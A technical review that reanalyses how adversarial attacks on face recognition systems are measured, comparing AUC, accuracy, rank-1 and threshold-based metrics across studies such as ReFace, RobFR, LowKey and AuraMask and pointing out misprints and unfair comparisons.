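RN-SF-1 has very different AUCs under the IN-SF-4 and RN-SF-6 attacks, 0.37 and 0.06, but its accuracy differs by only 2.4 points and its rank-1 accuracy by 2.1. Accuracy is near its floor, and rank-1 accuracy can't fall below zero. If the false match rate stayed at its clean level of about 5%, the network accepted roughly 6% of genuine pairs under the first attack and 2% under the second. Someone who wants to avoid recognition would gain little by using the second attack instead of the first.

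The measures can also rank networks differently before any attack. RN-AF-1, one of the ArcFace networks that Hussain added, has a lower clean AUC than RN-SF-1 (0.98 against 0.99) and lower accuracy (92.8% against 95.2%), but higher rank-1 accuracy (89.0% against 84.4%). The averages for larger sets of ArcFace and SphereFace networks differ in the same directions, so this pattern is unlikely to be specific to one network.

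The RN-SF-1 attack lowers AUC to 0.77 for the ArcFace network, RN-AF-1, and to 0.59 for RN-DID-1, so RN-AF-1 seems much more robust by that measure. The difference is smaller in rank-1 identification, where RN-AF-1 loses 79% of its correct answers, which leaves its accuracy at 18.3%, and RN-DID-1 loses 84%.

### An apparent reversal

On RN-SF-6, the RN-SF-1 attack looks stronger than the RN-DID-1 attack by AUC (0.59 against 0.64) but slightly weaker by rank-1 accuracy (18.0% against 17.4%).

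The difference in rank-1 accuracy is too small to mean anything by itself. The log appears to contain two runs of the same attack on IN-SF-1, with rank-1 accuracies of 43.5% and 44.0%, which presumably differ because the random galleries were different. Averaging over six networks should reduce this noise, but it can't remove the uncertainty from testing on only about 250 people.

A simpler explanation for the difference in AUC is that RN-SF-1 is almost certainly one of the six networks in RN-SF-6. Under the RN-SF-1 attack, the six networks' AUCs in the log are 0.76, 0.71, 0.77, 0.70, 0.56 and 0.03, and the last is almost identical to the result of the attack on RN-SF-1 itself. The average therefore combines one white-box attack with five transfer attacks, whereas the average for the RN-DID-1 attack covers six transfer attacks.

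Removing RN-SF-1 from both averages gives a fair comparison:

| Attack | AUC | Accuracy | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN-SF-1, on the other five networks | 0.70 | 67.4% | 21.5% |
| RN-DID-1, on the other five networks | 0.65 | 64.8% | 17.6% |

With RN-SF-1 excluded, the RN-DID-1 attack is stronger by all three measures. Including RN-SF-1 lowered the first attack's average AUC by 0.11, enough to reverse the order, because AUC can fall far below chance. It lowered average rank-1 accuracy by only 3.6 points, because accuracy can't fall much further when a network already identifies only a fifth of the people.

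The same overlap affects another result in the main table. Hussain and colleagues count the RN-SF-6 attack on RN-SF-1 as a transfer attack, but if RN-SF-6 includes RN-SF-1, they trained the attack on its own target. Judging by the log, RN-DID-1 and IN-SF-1 also seem to belong to their larger sets.

### A misprinted accuracy

Under two attacks, IN-SF-1 has almost the same AUC (0.87 and 0.88) and almost the same rank-1 accuracy, but its verification accuracy is 67.9% under the first and 82.3% under the second. A real threshold effect could produce this gap if one attack lowered all the scores together, but the effect would have to be large. If the false match rate stayed at its level on clean images, the network would have accepted about 41% of genuine pairs under the first attack and 70% under the second.

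The original paper already contains a reason for doubt. Under the same attack, the four networks in IN-SF-4 averaged 82.7% accuracy. If IN-SF-1 is one of them and scored 67.9%, the other three must have averaged 87.6%, although all four had similar accuracy on clean images.

The log gives an accuracy of 81.7% for IN-SF-1, both when the network is tested alone and as part of the set. The 67.9% is therefore almost certainly a misprint, and with the corrected figure the two attacks are about equally strong by every measure. Hussain's dissertation still has the 67.9%, though it corrects a smaller error by changing the clean accuracy for RN-DID-6 from 93.3% to 93.0%.

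### More correct searches than AUC predicts

Rank-1 accuracy under attack is much higher than the bell-curve model predicts from AUC. Under this model, an attack lowers all genuine scores equally. For RN-DID-1, an AUC of 0.59 would then correspond to a rank-1 accuracy of about 2% in a gallery of 100, but the measured value is 12.6%. For IN-SF-1, an AUC of 0.87 would correspond to about 20%, but the measured value is 43.5%.

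One possible reason is that each altered probe's scores fell together, which would lower AUC without changing any ranks. The average ranks in the log make it possible to check. Let A be the chance that the right person outscores a random other person in the same search. Each of the other m − 1 people in the gallery pushes the right person down one place with probability 1 − A, so

average rank = 1 + (m − 1)(1 − A)

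On IN-SF-1, the average rank under the RN-SF-1 attack was 15.4, so A is about 0.855. On RN-DID-1 it was 42.3, which gives an A of 0.583. In both cases A is about 0.01 below the verification AUC. It would be well above the AUC if the scores of whole searches had shifted together, so such shifts can't explain the extra correct answers.

The ranks must instead be more spread out than the model assumes. IN-SF-1 ranked the right person first in 43.5% of searches, and in the rest the right person's average rank was 26. If all genuine scores had fallen equally, far fewer searches would have succeeded, but the average rank in the failed ones would have been only about 18.

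An attack that damaged some photographs badly and hardly affected others would produce this pattern. A transfer attack relies on two networks making the same mistakes, which may happen for some faces and not others. The next table uses the scores and threshold of the running example to compare the measured results with an equal fall and with two simple versions of uneven damage. It gives the corrected accuracy for IN-SF-1.

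| Case | AUC | Accuracy | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN-DID-1, measured | 0.59 | 59.3% | 12.6% |
| All genuine scores fall equally | 0.59 | 52% | 2% |
| One probe in six unaffected, the rest score like strangers | 0.58 | 58% | 14% |
| IN-SF-1, measured | 0.87 | 81.7% | 43.5% |
| All genuine scores fall equally | 0.87 | 71% | 20% |
| Half of the probes unaffected, the rest fall to a mean of 0.93 | 0.87 | 77% | 42% |

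Uneven damage fits better in both cases. It also explains much of the accuracy gap, and I did not use that gap to choose the numbers.

The proportions are still only illustrative, and other uneven patterns would fit as well. Some of the surplus on RN-DID-1 existed before the attack. Its clean rank-1 accuracy was 78.0%, while the model predicts only about 65% from an AUC of 0.98. On IN-SF-1, the clean result is in line with the model, so the attack probably caused the surplus there. Results for individual photographs would directly test whether the damage is uneven. If it is, some altered probes should be identified correctly in nearly every gallery and others in almost none.

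### "Random guessing or worse"

Hussain and colleagues write that their best attacks on unseen networks reduce performance to the level of "random guessing or worse". Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, an accuracy of 50% on balanced pairs, and a rank-1 accuracy of 1% in a gallery of 100.

Their strongest attacks are the ones trained on sets of networks. Leaving out targets that probably belonged to the training set, there are 12 results for these attacks. AUC is below 0.5 in all 12, but accuracy is below 50% in only five, and rank-1 accuracy is below 1% in only four. These five results are typical:

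| Attack | Tested on | AUC | Accuracy | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN-SF-6 | RN-DID-1 | 0.12 | 48.5% | 0.2% |
| RN-DID-6 | RN-SF-1 | 0.13 | 48.8% | 0.7% |
| IN-SF-4 | RN-SF-1 | 0.37 | 50.8% | 2.2% |
| RN-SF-6 | IN-SF-1 | 0.35 | 53.4% | 5.3% |
| RN-DID-6 | IN-SF-1 | 0.45 | 57.2% | 8.6% |

The claim holds on all three measures when the attack moves from one ResNet to another that differs only in its training method. When the attack moves between ResNet and Inception, the claim holds for AUC but usually not for the other two measures.

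A network can do worse than guessing by one measure and better by another because the attack affects some searches much more than others. Under the RN-SF-6 attack, the networks in IN-SF-4 ranked the right person 64th out of 100 on average, compared with 50.5 for guessing. But they put the right person first in 5.1% of searches, about five times as often as guessing would. The 5.1% is more relevant than the average rank to someone who hopes the attack will hide them.

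### Amazon and Microsoft

Hussain and colleagues also trained an attack on RN-SF-6 and IN-SF-4 together and tested it against two commercial services, Amazon's Rekognition (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure. They used 500 genuine and 500 impostor pairs, and a threshold of 0.5 on each service's own scale. The last column follows from the accuracy and the TMR.

| Service | Images | Accuracy | TMR | Rank-1 | Impostor pairs accepted |
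|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Clean | 95.5% | 91.0% | 82.0% | 0 |
| AWS | Attacked | 64.7% | 30.2% | 16.4% | 4 |
| Azure | Clean | 91.0% | 83.0% | not tested | 5 |
| Azure | Attacked | 50.1% | 2.1% | not tested | about 10 |

Azure's accuracy fell to the level of chance, but AWS stayed well above it. The AWS searches used a gallery of 500 people, where guessing would be right 0.2% of the time, so a rank-1 accuracy of 16.4% is 82 times the chance rate. The loss is still severe, because the service found only a fifth of the people it had found before. The 16.4% isn't directly comparable with the results for galleries of 100.

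According to Hussain, the 500 people in the gallery came from the VGGFace2 test set. That set contains exactly 500 people, so the gallery probably included the half whose photographs Hussain and colleagues used to train the attack. This could make the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be on new faces.

The paper leaves unclear whether the impostor pairs contained altered photographs, but the last column offers some evidence. The number of false matches rose for both AWS and Azure, so the impostor pairs must have changed, either because they included altered photographs or because Hussain and colleagues drew new pairs. The increases are too small to establish that the attack makes false matches more likely. Azure's count is only approximate, because a TMR of 2.1% is impossible with exactly 500 genuine pairs (10 matches would be 2.0% and 11 would be 2.2%). The service may have found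 no face in a few of the photographs.

The white-box attack on RN-DID-1, which had an AUC of 0.04 and an accuracy of 49.4%, provides better evidence. If the impostor pairs were unaltered, the false match rate would have stayed at its clean value of about 6.7%, and an accuracy of 49.4% would require a TMR of 5.5%. Each accepted genuine pair would outscore at least 93.3% of the impostor pairs, so the accepted pairs alone would contribute at least 0.055 × 0.933 = 0.051 to the AUC, more than the reported 0.04. The false match rate must therefore have been lower than 6.7%. If the network accepted almost no genuine pairs, the rate was about 1%.

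The argument depends on the two clean error rates being nearly equal on the test images, as they should be at an equal-error threshold. A false match rate slightly below 6% would barely avoid the contradiction, and only if almost every rejected genuine pair scored lower than every impostor pair. It is much more likely that the impostor pairs also contained altered photographs. If so, the AUCs in *ReFace* are not comparable with AUCs from tests that alter only the genuine pairs.

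## Attack success rates, fixed false match rates and searches that may find nobody

The best-known benchmarks of face recognition under attack mostly use different measures from *ReFace*. Some report an attack success rate, and others report TMR at a fixed FMR. People who run real searches often set a minimum score, so a search can end without naming anyone. Each of these measures needs a threshold, and researchers choose it in very different ways.

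### What counts as a successful attack

Yang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of attacked pairs that the system gets wrong. A dodging test contains only genuine pairs and an impersonation test only impostor pairs, so at a threshold t

dodging success = 1 − TMR(t) on attacked genuine pairs

impersonation success = FMR(t) on attacked impostor pairs

Both rates depend on the threshold. As before, a stricter one makes dodging easier and impersonation harder.

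Two tests of Microsoft's face service show how the choice of threshold can affect published results. In *RobFR*, Yang and colleagues used 0.326, the value that gave the highest accuracy on LFW, while Hussain and colleagues used 0.5 in *ReFace*. If the service's scale didn't change between the two tests, a genuine pair that scored 0.4 after an attack would count as a success for the attacker in *ReFace* and a failure in *RobFR*.

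The success rate also depends on how much the attacker may change the photograph. For each pair, *RobFR* searches for the smallest change that fools the system, then plots the share of pairs fooled at every limit. If the smallest changes for five pairs are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9 brightness steps, the success rate is 60% at a limit of 4 steps and 100% at a limit of 16, and the median smallest change is 2 steps. The full curve is useful because strong attacks often succeed on nearly every pair at the usual limits, so two networks can both have a success rate of 100% even if one takes a much larger change to fool.

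Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary networks, nine networks with defences and two commercial services. They concluded that accurate training methods such as ArcFace and CosFace did not make networks substantially more robust, and that a network's architecture affected robustness more than its training objective did. Adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images, was the best defence but lowered accuracy on clean images. These 2020 results describe an older generation of networks.

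Comparisons between the networks also depend on their thresholds. Yang and colleagues gave each network the threshold that was most accurate on LFW, where 13 of the 15 ordinary networks were at least 99% accurate. A network with 99.7% accuracy makes only about 18 errors in 6,000 pairs, so a range of thresholds would do almost equally well, and chance partly determines which one comes out best. A network with a low similarity threshold will seem good at resisting dodging and bad at resisting impersonation. It helps that *RobFR* tests both attacks, because if one network resists both better than another, the threshold can't be the reason.

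### A fixed false match rate

To report the true match rate (TMR) at a fixed false match rate (FMR), researchers choose a target FMR such as 1%, find the threshold at which the system accepts that share of impostor pairs (images of two different people), and measure the TMR there. Every system then has the same FMR, which makes systems easier to compare than at their default thresholds.

As with accuracy, researchers can keep the threshold set on clean images or set a new one using a set that includes attacked images. A new threshold keeps the false match rate at its target, but an operator would not have known to use it.

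In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) used this measure in an early comparison of four deep networks and a commercial system that did not use deep learning. Their main attacks were crude and easy to see. One drew thin black lines across the photograph, and another flipped the most significant bits of randomly chosen pixels. They distorted a random half of a dataset of 4,688 photographs of 293 people and recalculated all the scores. The table gives the TMR at an FMR of 1%.

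| System | Clean | Grid lines | Bit noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, not deep | 40.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% |
| OpenFace | 39.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| VGG-Face | 54.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| LightCNN | 60.1% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| L-CSSE | 61.2% | 43.1% | 36.9% |

Goswami and colleagues concluded that these distortions hurt deep networks more than the commercial system. In percentage points, this is true of all four networks. However, L-CSSE lost only 30% of its correct matches when grid lines were added, compared with 40% for the commercial system, and was still far more accurate afterwards. The paper's text also understates the worst result, VGG-Face's loss from grid lines. It gives the loss as 28.1 points, which is the figure for a second dataset, but the loss here is 51.1 points.

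The threshold that gives VGG-Face an FMR of 1% must have risen when photographs were distorted. If half of the photographs, chosen at random, are distorted, about a quarter of the genuine pairs still consist of two clean photographs. At the clean threshold, VGG-Face would accept 54.3% of those pairs, which alone would give a TMR of about 13.6%. The reported values are only 3.2% and 1.3%. The threshold probably rose because the network gives two different people a higher similarity score when both photographs have lines across them. An operator who kept the clean threshold would have seen a smaller fall in TMR, but an FMR above the intended 1%.

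*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of system and used a fixed FMR for only one. Its "closed" systems are classifiers that choose among 100 people from their training data, with no threshold. Its "open" systems compare two photographs of someone who was usually not in the training data, with the threshold set for an FMR of 0.1%. "Open" here does not mean a search that may find nobody. The table shows how often dodging succeeded when the attacker knew neither the network's architecture nor its training data.

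| Attack | VGGFace, closed | VGGFace, open | FaceNet, closed | FaceNet, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Eyeglass frames | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that open systems are more vulnerable. That is true for the stickers, glasses and masks, but the pixel attack worked better against the closed systems.

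The different decision rules probably explain part of the gap. A classifier makes a mistake only if one of the 99 other people gets a higher score. The verification system makes a mistake whenever the score drops below a level that only one stranger in 1,000 would reach. In the running example, the attacked scores would fail in 82% of searches of a 100-person gallery and 94% of verification attempts at an FMR of 0.1%. An open system can therefore look weaker even if its scores are just as good. The pixel results go against the direction that the decision rules favour, which makes them more interesting. Still, each rate comes from only 100 photographs, and the two kinds of system were tested on different people.

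They also found that stickers fooled the FaceNet classifier 92% of the time when the attacker knew its architecture but not its training data, and 1% of the time when the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture.

### Searches with a minimum score

In an open-gallery search, the person in the probe may not be enrolled, and the system returns only candidates who reach a threshold. Massoli, Falchi and Amato (2020), in *Cross-Resolution Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, define its two error rates, following the face identification protocol of the US standards institute NIST:

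- the false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person scores below the threshold or ranks too low to be returned;
- the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for unenrolled people that return somebody.

A stranger can be falsely matched to anyone in the gallery, so the FPIR rises with gallery size. If the scores are independent, a gallery of m people gives

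FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^m

An FMR of 0.01% produces an FPIR of 1% in a gallery of 100 people and 63% in a gallery of 10,000. At a threshold that seems strict for unlocking a phone, most searches of the larger gallery for someone who isn't in it would return a wrong name.

The stricter threshold also makes a search more likely to miss an enrolled person. The next table applies the running example to a gallery of 100, with each threshold set on clean images. A search succeeds only if the right person ranks first and reaches the threshold.

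| Rule | Right person returned, clean | Right person returned, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum score (rank-1 accuracy) | 77% | 18% |
| Minimum score with an FPIR of 10% | 57% | 6% |
| Minimum score with an FPIR of 1% | 33% | 1.3% |

An attack can cause a miss without changing the ranking. Suppose the right person has a cosine of 0.62 with the probe, the closest rival has 0.30, and the minimum score is 0.42. If an attack halves every score, the right person still ranks first but scores 0.31, so the system returns nobody. The idealized attack described earlier, which halves all the cosines, leaves rank-1 accuracy at 77%, but at the threshold for an FPIR of 1% it cuts the share of enrolled people returned from 33% to almost zero. An investigator who looked at the top candidate regardless of score would be unaffected, but an automatic alert would almost never go off.

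The same attack would lower the FPIR if unenrolled people used it, because it would halve their scores too. A fall in FPIR during an attack is therefore evidence of robustness only if the miss rate has stayed low.

Massoli and colleagues used both kinds of search to compare a standard network with one trained on images of several resolutions. Their gallery held one averaged embedding for each of 8,631 people, and they searched it with 1,000 photographs of 100 of those people. For the open-gallery test, they removed 50 of these 100 people from the gallery.

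On clean, full-resolution photographs, the standard network had a rank-1 accuracy of 99.9%. Under the stronger version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the reported value was 2.3%. Massoli and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of resilience, which makes sense if a search of an attacked image counts as correct when it returns the person the attacker wanted to resemble. On this reading, the attack fooled the network's own classifier every time but put the intended victim first in only 2.3% of searches. The figure then doesn't measure whether the right person still ranked first, so it can't show how well the attack hides anyone.

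In the open-gallery test, the FPIR at a miss rate of 1% was 1.0% for the standard network on clean full-resolution images and at least 95% under all nine versions of the attacks on the classifier. Missing so few attacked images requires a threshold so low that almost every search returns somebody. The measure then barely separates strong attacks from weak ones. Two attacks with rank-1 values of 2.3% and 25.1% had FPIRs of 99.4% and 99.5%. Fixing the FPIR on clean images and reporting the miss rate under attack would be more informative and closer to how an operator would have to set the system up.

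Massoli and colleagues call it "undeniable" that the network trained on several resolutions was more resilient at every resolution. Their rank-1 values for attacks on the classifier support this at 16 pixels, where that network had the lower value in eight of nine cases, but it did so in only five of nine at full resolution. The claim relies more on a separate attack, which imitates another person's embedding and was also much better at fooling both networks in searches.

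### A test suite and a competition

More recently, researchers have tried to make robustness tests easier to repeat. Running an attack against each new network is slow, since it can take 20 to 200 steps per image. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) instead provides attacked photographs that testers can run through any system once. The suite, RobFace, has separate sets for alterations including small pixel changes, glasses, patches, masks, lighting, pose and ageing. One set contains 2,334 pairs in which glasses cover at most 5% of the image.

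The RobFace score is the share of attacked pairs that the system still judges correctly, or 1 minus the attack success rate. Like other accuracy figures, it depends on the system's threshold.

Zhang and Sun generated many candidate images and selected a suite of them whose scores correlated well with the results of slower methods on a group of networks, then checked the correlation on other networks. They report that the suite is more than 200 times faster than existing approaches. Because a developer could train a system to pass a fixed set of images, Zhang and Sun also offer a way to randomize the suite with a secret seed.

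High correlation makes the suite suitable for ranking systems or checking whether a new version is worse than the last, but the success rates themselves may still be wrong. If the suite's attacks always succeeded half as often as attacks tailored to each system, the correlation would be perfect, but the suite would badly underestimate the danger from someone who designs an attack for one particular system.

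Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, describe a competition in which teams submitted recognition systems and the organizers attacked them with images prepared on a different network. The private test set had 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 impostor pairs, from which the organizers made 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. They ranked the systems by a combined score:

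robustness score = (1 − EER under attack) × (1 − attack success rate)

The winning system blurred each photograph slightly before a FaceNet network processed it. Its EER on clean images was 4.1%. The table shows its results for each attack, including two kinds of distortion that Goswami and colleagues tested in 2018.

| Attack | Success rate | EER | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, grid lines | 71.1% | 24.2% | 0.22 |
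| Dodging, bit noise | 81.8% | 22.9% | 0.14 |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 11.7% | 0.52 |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 6.5% | 0.80 |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.90 |

PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM calculate their changes from a substitute network, and blurring seems to remove much of their effect. The grid lines and bit noise need no network and did far more damage.

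The success rate and the EER can seem to conflict because the EER uses a threshold chosen after the attack, so it understates the damage, as it did in the running example. With grid lines, the success rate suggests that the system failed on most genuine pairs, while the EER of 24.2% suggests that it got about three quarters of them right. Tremoço and colleagues don't state the threshold behind their success rates, so those rates can't be compared with results from other tests.

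A more serious problem is that the combined score can rank random guessing above real systems. A system that accepted pairs by tossing a coin would have an EER of 50% and an attack success rate of 50%, which gives a score of 0.25. That is higher than the competition winner's scores on grid lines and bit noise, and higher than the last-placed system's overall score of 0.24. The last-placed system even had the best score of any entry on grid lines (0.26), although its EER on clean photographs was 39%, which left it little accuracy to lose.

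Tremoço and colleagues also conclude that dodging does more damage than impersonation. Under the two attacks used for both dodging and impersonation, three of the four submitted systems scored lower for dodging, but the last-placed system scored slightly lower for impersonation. A different threshold could have changed the comparison.

### Measures for real decisions

Surveys offer limited help in choosing a measure. Kilany and Mahfouz's survey, published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, lists accuracy, TMR at a preset FMR, the EER and the ROC curve. These are the usual measures for verification on clean images, and the survey doesn't specify whether to keep the threshold set on clean images when testing attacked ones. Its section on measures also omits gallery searches. The survey quotes a TMR of 99.27% for FaceNet at an FMR of 0.001%, and a 97.22% success rate for a dodging attack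 called AdvFaces. Before combining these numbers to estimate how often FaceNet would fail, an operator would need to know that both refer to the same network and threshold.

According to Tremoço and colleagues, NIST's large evaluations of commercial face recognition cover fakes presented to a camera but do not explicitly address adversarial images.

The competition had a separate track for detecting altered images. Its two measures, which follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for detecting fakes, are the share of attacked images that the detector passes as clean and the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. The best detector overall passed 0.19% of attacked images and flagged 3.5% of clean ones. If a phone refused every flagged image, the detector alone would cause about one in 29 ordinary attempts to fail. At a border, officers could check flagged travellers by hand, and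 a dodger whom the detector caught would attract attention instead of avoiding it.

The two search errors matter to different people. If 10,000 people who are not on a watchlist pass a camera in a day, an FPIR of 1% means 100 false alerts for staff to deal with, and possibly 100 people stopped for no reason. The miss rate is how often someone on the list gets past. The following table shows which measure answers which question.

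| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Could a stranger unlock a phone with an altered image? | Impersonation success rate at the phone's own threshold |
| Could an altered image stop the owner from unlocking it? | TMR on attacked genuine pairs at the same threshold |
| Would a police search that lists ten candidates include the right person? | Top-ten accuracy on attacked probes, in a gallery of realistic size |
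| Could someone on a watchlist get past a camera? | Miss rate under attack, at a threshold that keeps the clean FPIR acceptable |
| Could someone who is not on the list set off an alert? | FPIR on attacked images of unlisted people, at the same threshold |

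## What a fair comparison of clean and attacked results holds constant

Even with a suitable measure, a comparison of clean and attacked results can be unfair, because the results also depend on which photographs researchers alter, which trials they count and where they set each network's threshold.

### Which photograph the attacker alters

Hussain and colleagues altered the probe, which suits an attacker who controls the photograph used in the search. People who post photographs of themselves usually don't control that photograph. A company may collect their posts into a gallery, then search it with a new picture from someone else's camera. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for these people, so it alters the enrolled photographs and leaves the probes clean.

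Cherepanova and colleagues used FaceScrub, which has more than 100,000 photographs of 530 people, and added a million photographs of other people as extra wrong answers. Nine tenths of each FaceScrub person's photographs went into the gallery, and the rest served as probes. They then chose 100 of these people at random and altered all their gallery photographs, to imitate a small group of users of a protection tool among many non-users. The table shows rank-1 and rank-50 accuracy for these 100 people on Amazon's service, with ranks counting photographs rather than people. It includes Fawkes, an earlier protection tool, for comparison.

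| Enrolled photographs | Rank 1 | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Fawkes would make software that accepts the top candidate lose about one in six of its correct matches, but an investigator who looked through 50 candidates would lose almost none. Cherepanova and colleagues consider rank 50 more realistic because police often compile a list of suspects.

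Altering the probe changes every score in a search, while altering one enrolled photograph changes only that photograph's score. Suppose an attack halves all the cosines of an altered photograph, and that before the attack the right person scores 0.60 and the closest rival 0.35:

| Altered photographs | Right person's score | Rival's score | Right person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 |
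| Probe | 0.30 | 0.175 | 1 |
| Right person's enrolled photograph | 0.30 | 0.35 | 2 |
| All enrolled photographs | 0.30 | 0.175 | 1 |

The genuine score is 0.30 in all three attacks, so the TMR is the same for each. The last row also suggests that a protection tool could work less well if everyone used it, because the rivals' scores would fall too.

In verification, researchers also have to decide whether to alter the impostor pairs. In the running example, this choice can change AUC from 0.86 to 0.99.

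The number of enrolled photographs per person also matters, because each extra photograph is another chance of a match. In a smaller test on full-size photographs, where LowKey was less effective, Amazon's service put the right person in the top 50 in 32.5% of searches when each person had about 17 enrolled photographs, and in 11% when each had five. If every enrolled photograph had an independent 2.3% chance of reaching the top 50, 17 photographs would give 33% and five would give 11%. The close agreement with the measured rates may be partly luck, since the test included only ten people.

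Both photographs may also be altered, for instance when a company compares two posts by the same user. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuraMask* with privacy filters that imitate popular Instagram filters. One of them, a version of "Sutro" trained against two networks, lowered ArcFace's TMR from 90.5% to 11.7% when applied to one photograph of each pair, but raised it to 97% when applied to both. The filter probably moves everyone's embedding in a similar direction, in which case filtered photographs of different people would also get higher similarity scores. The test can't confirm this because it contained only genuine pairs.

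Lagogiannis and colleagues suggest that users could keep more protection by putting different filters on different photographs. They tested all six pairs of four filters. On ArcFace, mixing filters helped only when one of them was Sutro. The TMR was 9% or less for the three pairs that included Sutro and at least 88% for the other three.

### The same photograph or another one

A dodging test also needs a reference photograph to compare with the altered one. It can be the unaltered original or a different photograph of the same person, and Lagogiannis and colleagues report both:

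- In the same-photograph test, they compared 6,530 altered photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr with their own originals and counted how many pairs still matched. Without any alteration, the result is necessarily 100%. They call this the worst case for the user, because the searcher already has the original.
- In the other-photograph test, they took 1,100 genuine pairs from LFW, altered one photograph in each pair and measured the TMR.

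An attack can fail when the altered photograph is compared with its original but succeed when it is compared with another photograph of the same person. Suppose the threshold is a cosine of 0.30, the altered photograph has a cosine of 0.45 with its original, and the original has a cosine of 0.55 with the other photograph. If the part of the altered embedding that is orthogonal to the original's embedding is also orthogonal to the other photograph's, the altered photograph's cosine with the other photograph is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. This is below the threshold, so the system doesn't match those two photographs, although it still matches the altered photograph to its original.

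The measured results differ much more:

| Protection | Network | TMR, same photograph | TMR, another photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | ArcFace | 97.4% | 12.2% |
| Sutro filter | ArcFace | 2.4% | 11.7% |
| LowKey | FaceNet | 47.0% | 2.6% |
| Sutro filter | FaceNet | 17.1% | 13.8% |

On ArcFace, LowKey looks almost useless and the Sutro filter looks excellent when the reference is the same photograph, but the two are nearly tied when the reference is a different photograph. On FaceNet, which was not used to train the filter, the order reverses.

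The choice of reference photograph can't be the only cause, because comparing against a different photograph should make the attacker's task easier, and on ArcFace the Sutro filter did worse in that test. The two tests also used different collections and different crops. The same-photograph test closely resembles how Lagogiannis and colleagues trained their filters, which was to move Flickr photographs away from their own originals, using the same central crop. LowKey's developers designed it to work through face detection and alignment, which the same-photograph test leaves out. To isolate the effect of the reference, researchers would have to compare the same altered photographs, cropped in the same way, with both kinds of reference.

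On FaceNet in the other-photograph test, LowKey outperformed all 40 filters that Lagogiannis and colleagues trained against two networks. LowKey left a TMR of 2.6%, and the best of the filters left 6.6%. The researchers' conclusion that these filters outperformed LowKey and Fawkes on every network tested therefore doesn't hold in this case.

A same-photograph test is reasonable if the searcher may already have the original, perhaps because the user posted it before using the tool. The other-photograph test is more relevant for someone who worries about being identified from a new camera picture. Parlayıcı and colleagues mainly use the person's own clean photograph as the reference, and add a gallery of independent photographs to check what the results mean in practice.

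### Which trials count

Face recognition systems get some trials wrong even without an attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers often, but not always, count an adversarial image as a success only if the system judged the original image correctly. In *RobFR*, Yang and colleagues count every pair. Under that rule, a filter that did nothing would have a dodging success rate of about 20% on the VGGFace network in the AuraMask test, because the network already rejected about 20% of the unaltered genuine pairs.

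There are three common ways to express the damage:

- the absolute drop is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy;
- the relative drop is the absolute drop divided by clean accuracy;
- the conditional success rate is the share of originally correct trials that the attack turns into errors.

The relative drop and the conditional success rate are equal unless the system gets some trials wrong on the clean image and right on the attacked one. This can happen in a search if the attack lowers another person's score more than the correct person's.

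Two networks from *ReFace* show how the choice can change the conclusion. Hussain and colleagues attacked both with images prepared on the same Inception network. They don't report how individual searches changed, so the last row is based on the assumption that 40 of every 1,000 searches went from wrong to right for RN-SF-1 and 10 of every 1,000 for RN-DID-1.

| Rank-1 result | RN-SF-1 | RN-DID-1 | Which looks more robust |
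|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.4% | 78.0% | |
| Attacked accuracy | 30.3% | 26.1% | RN-SF-1 |
| Absolute drop | 54.1 points | 51.9 points | RN-DID-1 |
| Relative drop | 64.1% | 66.5% | RN-SF-1 |
| Conditional success rate (partly invented) | 68.8% | 67.8% | RN-DID-1 |

The differences are small for a test on about 250 people, so neither network is clearly more robust. More generally, the absolute drop favours networks with less accuracy to lose, and a network that guessed at random would have no drop. For an operator choosing between these two networks, the clean and attacked accuracies are more useful than any of the drops, and RN-SF-1 correctly identifies more people in both conditions.

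The conditional success rate helps measure the effect of the attack itself because it excludes trials the network already got wrong on clean images. However, two networks may get different trials right, and the more accurate network's set probably includes more difficult photographs. Researchers can compare both networks on the same set by counting only the trials that both got right on clean images, though the result then describes easier photographs than either system would face in practice.

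### Thresholds for two networks

Because the range of cosine scores varies between networks, a shared threshold can make two equally robust networks look very different. Suppose network B gives every pair half the cosine that network A gives it, so both networks rank all pairs identically. Let A's impostor scores average 0, its clean genuine scores 0.5 and its attacked genuine scores 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. B's means and standard deviations are half as large.

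| Network and threshold | FMR, clean | TMR, clean | TMR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.233 | 1% | 99.6% | 75% |
| B at 0.233 | 0.0002% | 64% | 5% |
| B at 0.116 | 1% | 99.6% | 75% |

The shared threshold gives B a far stricter FMR than A, which makes B seem to collapse under attack. The difference disappears when each network has its own threshold, set at a clean FMR of 1%. For an impersonation attack, the shared threshold would instead make B look much more robust than A.

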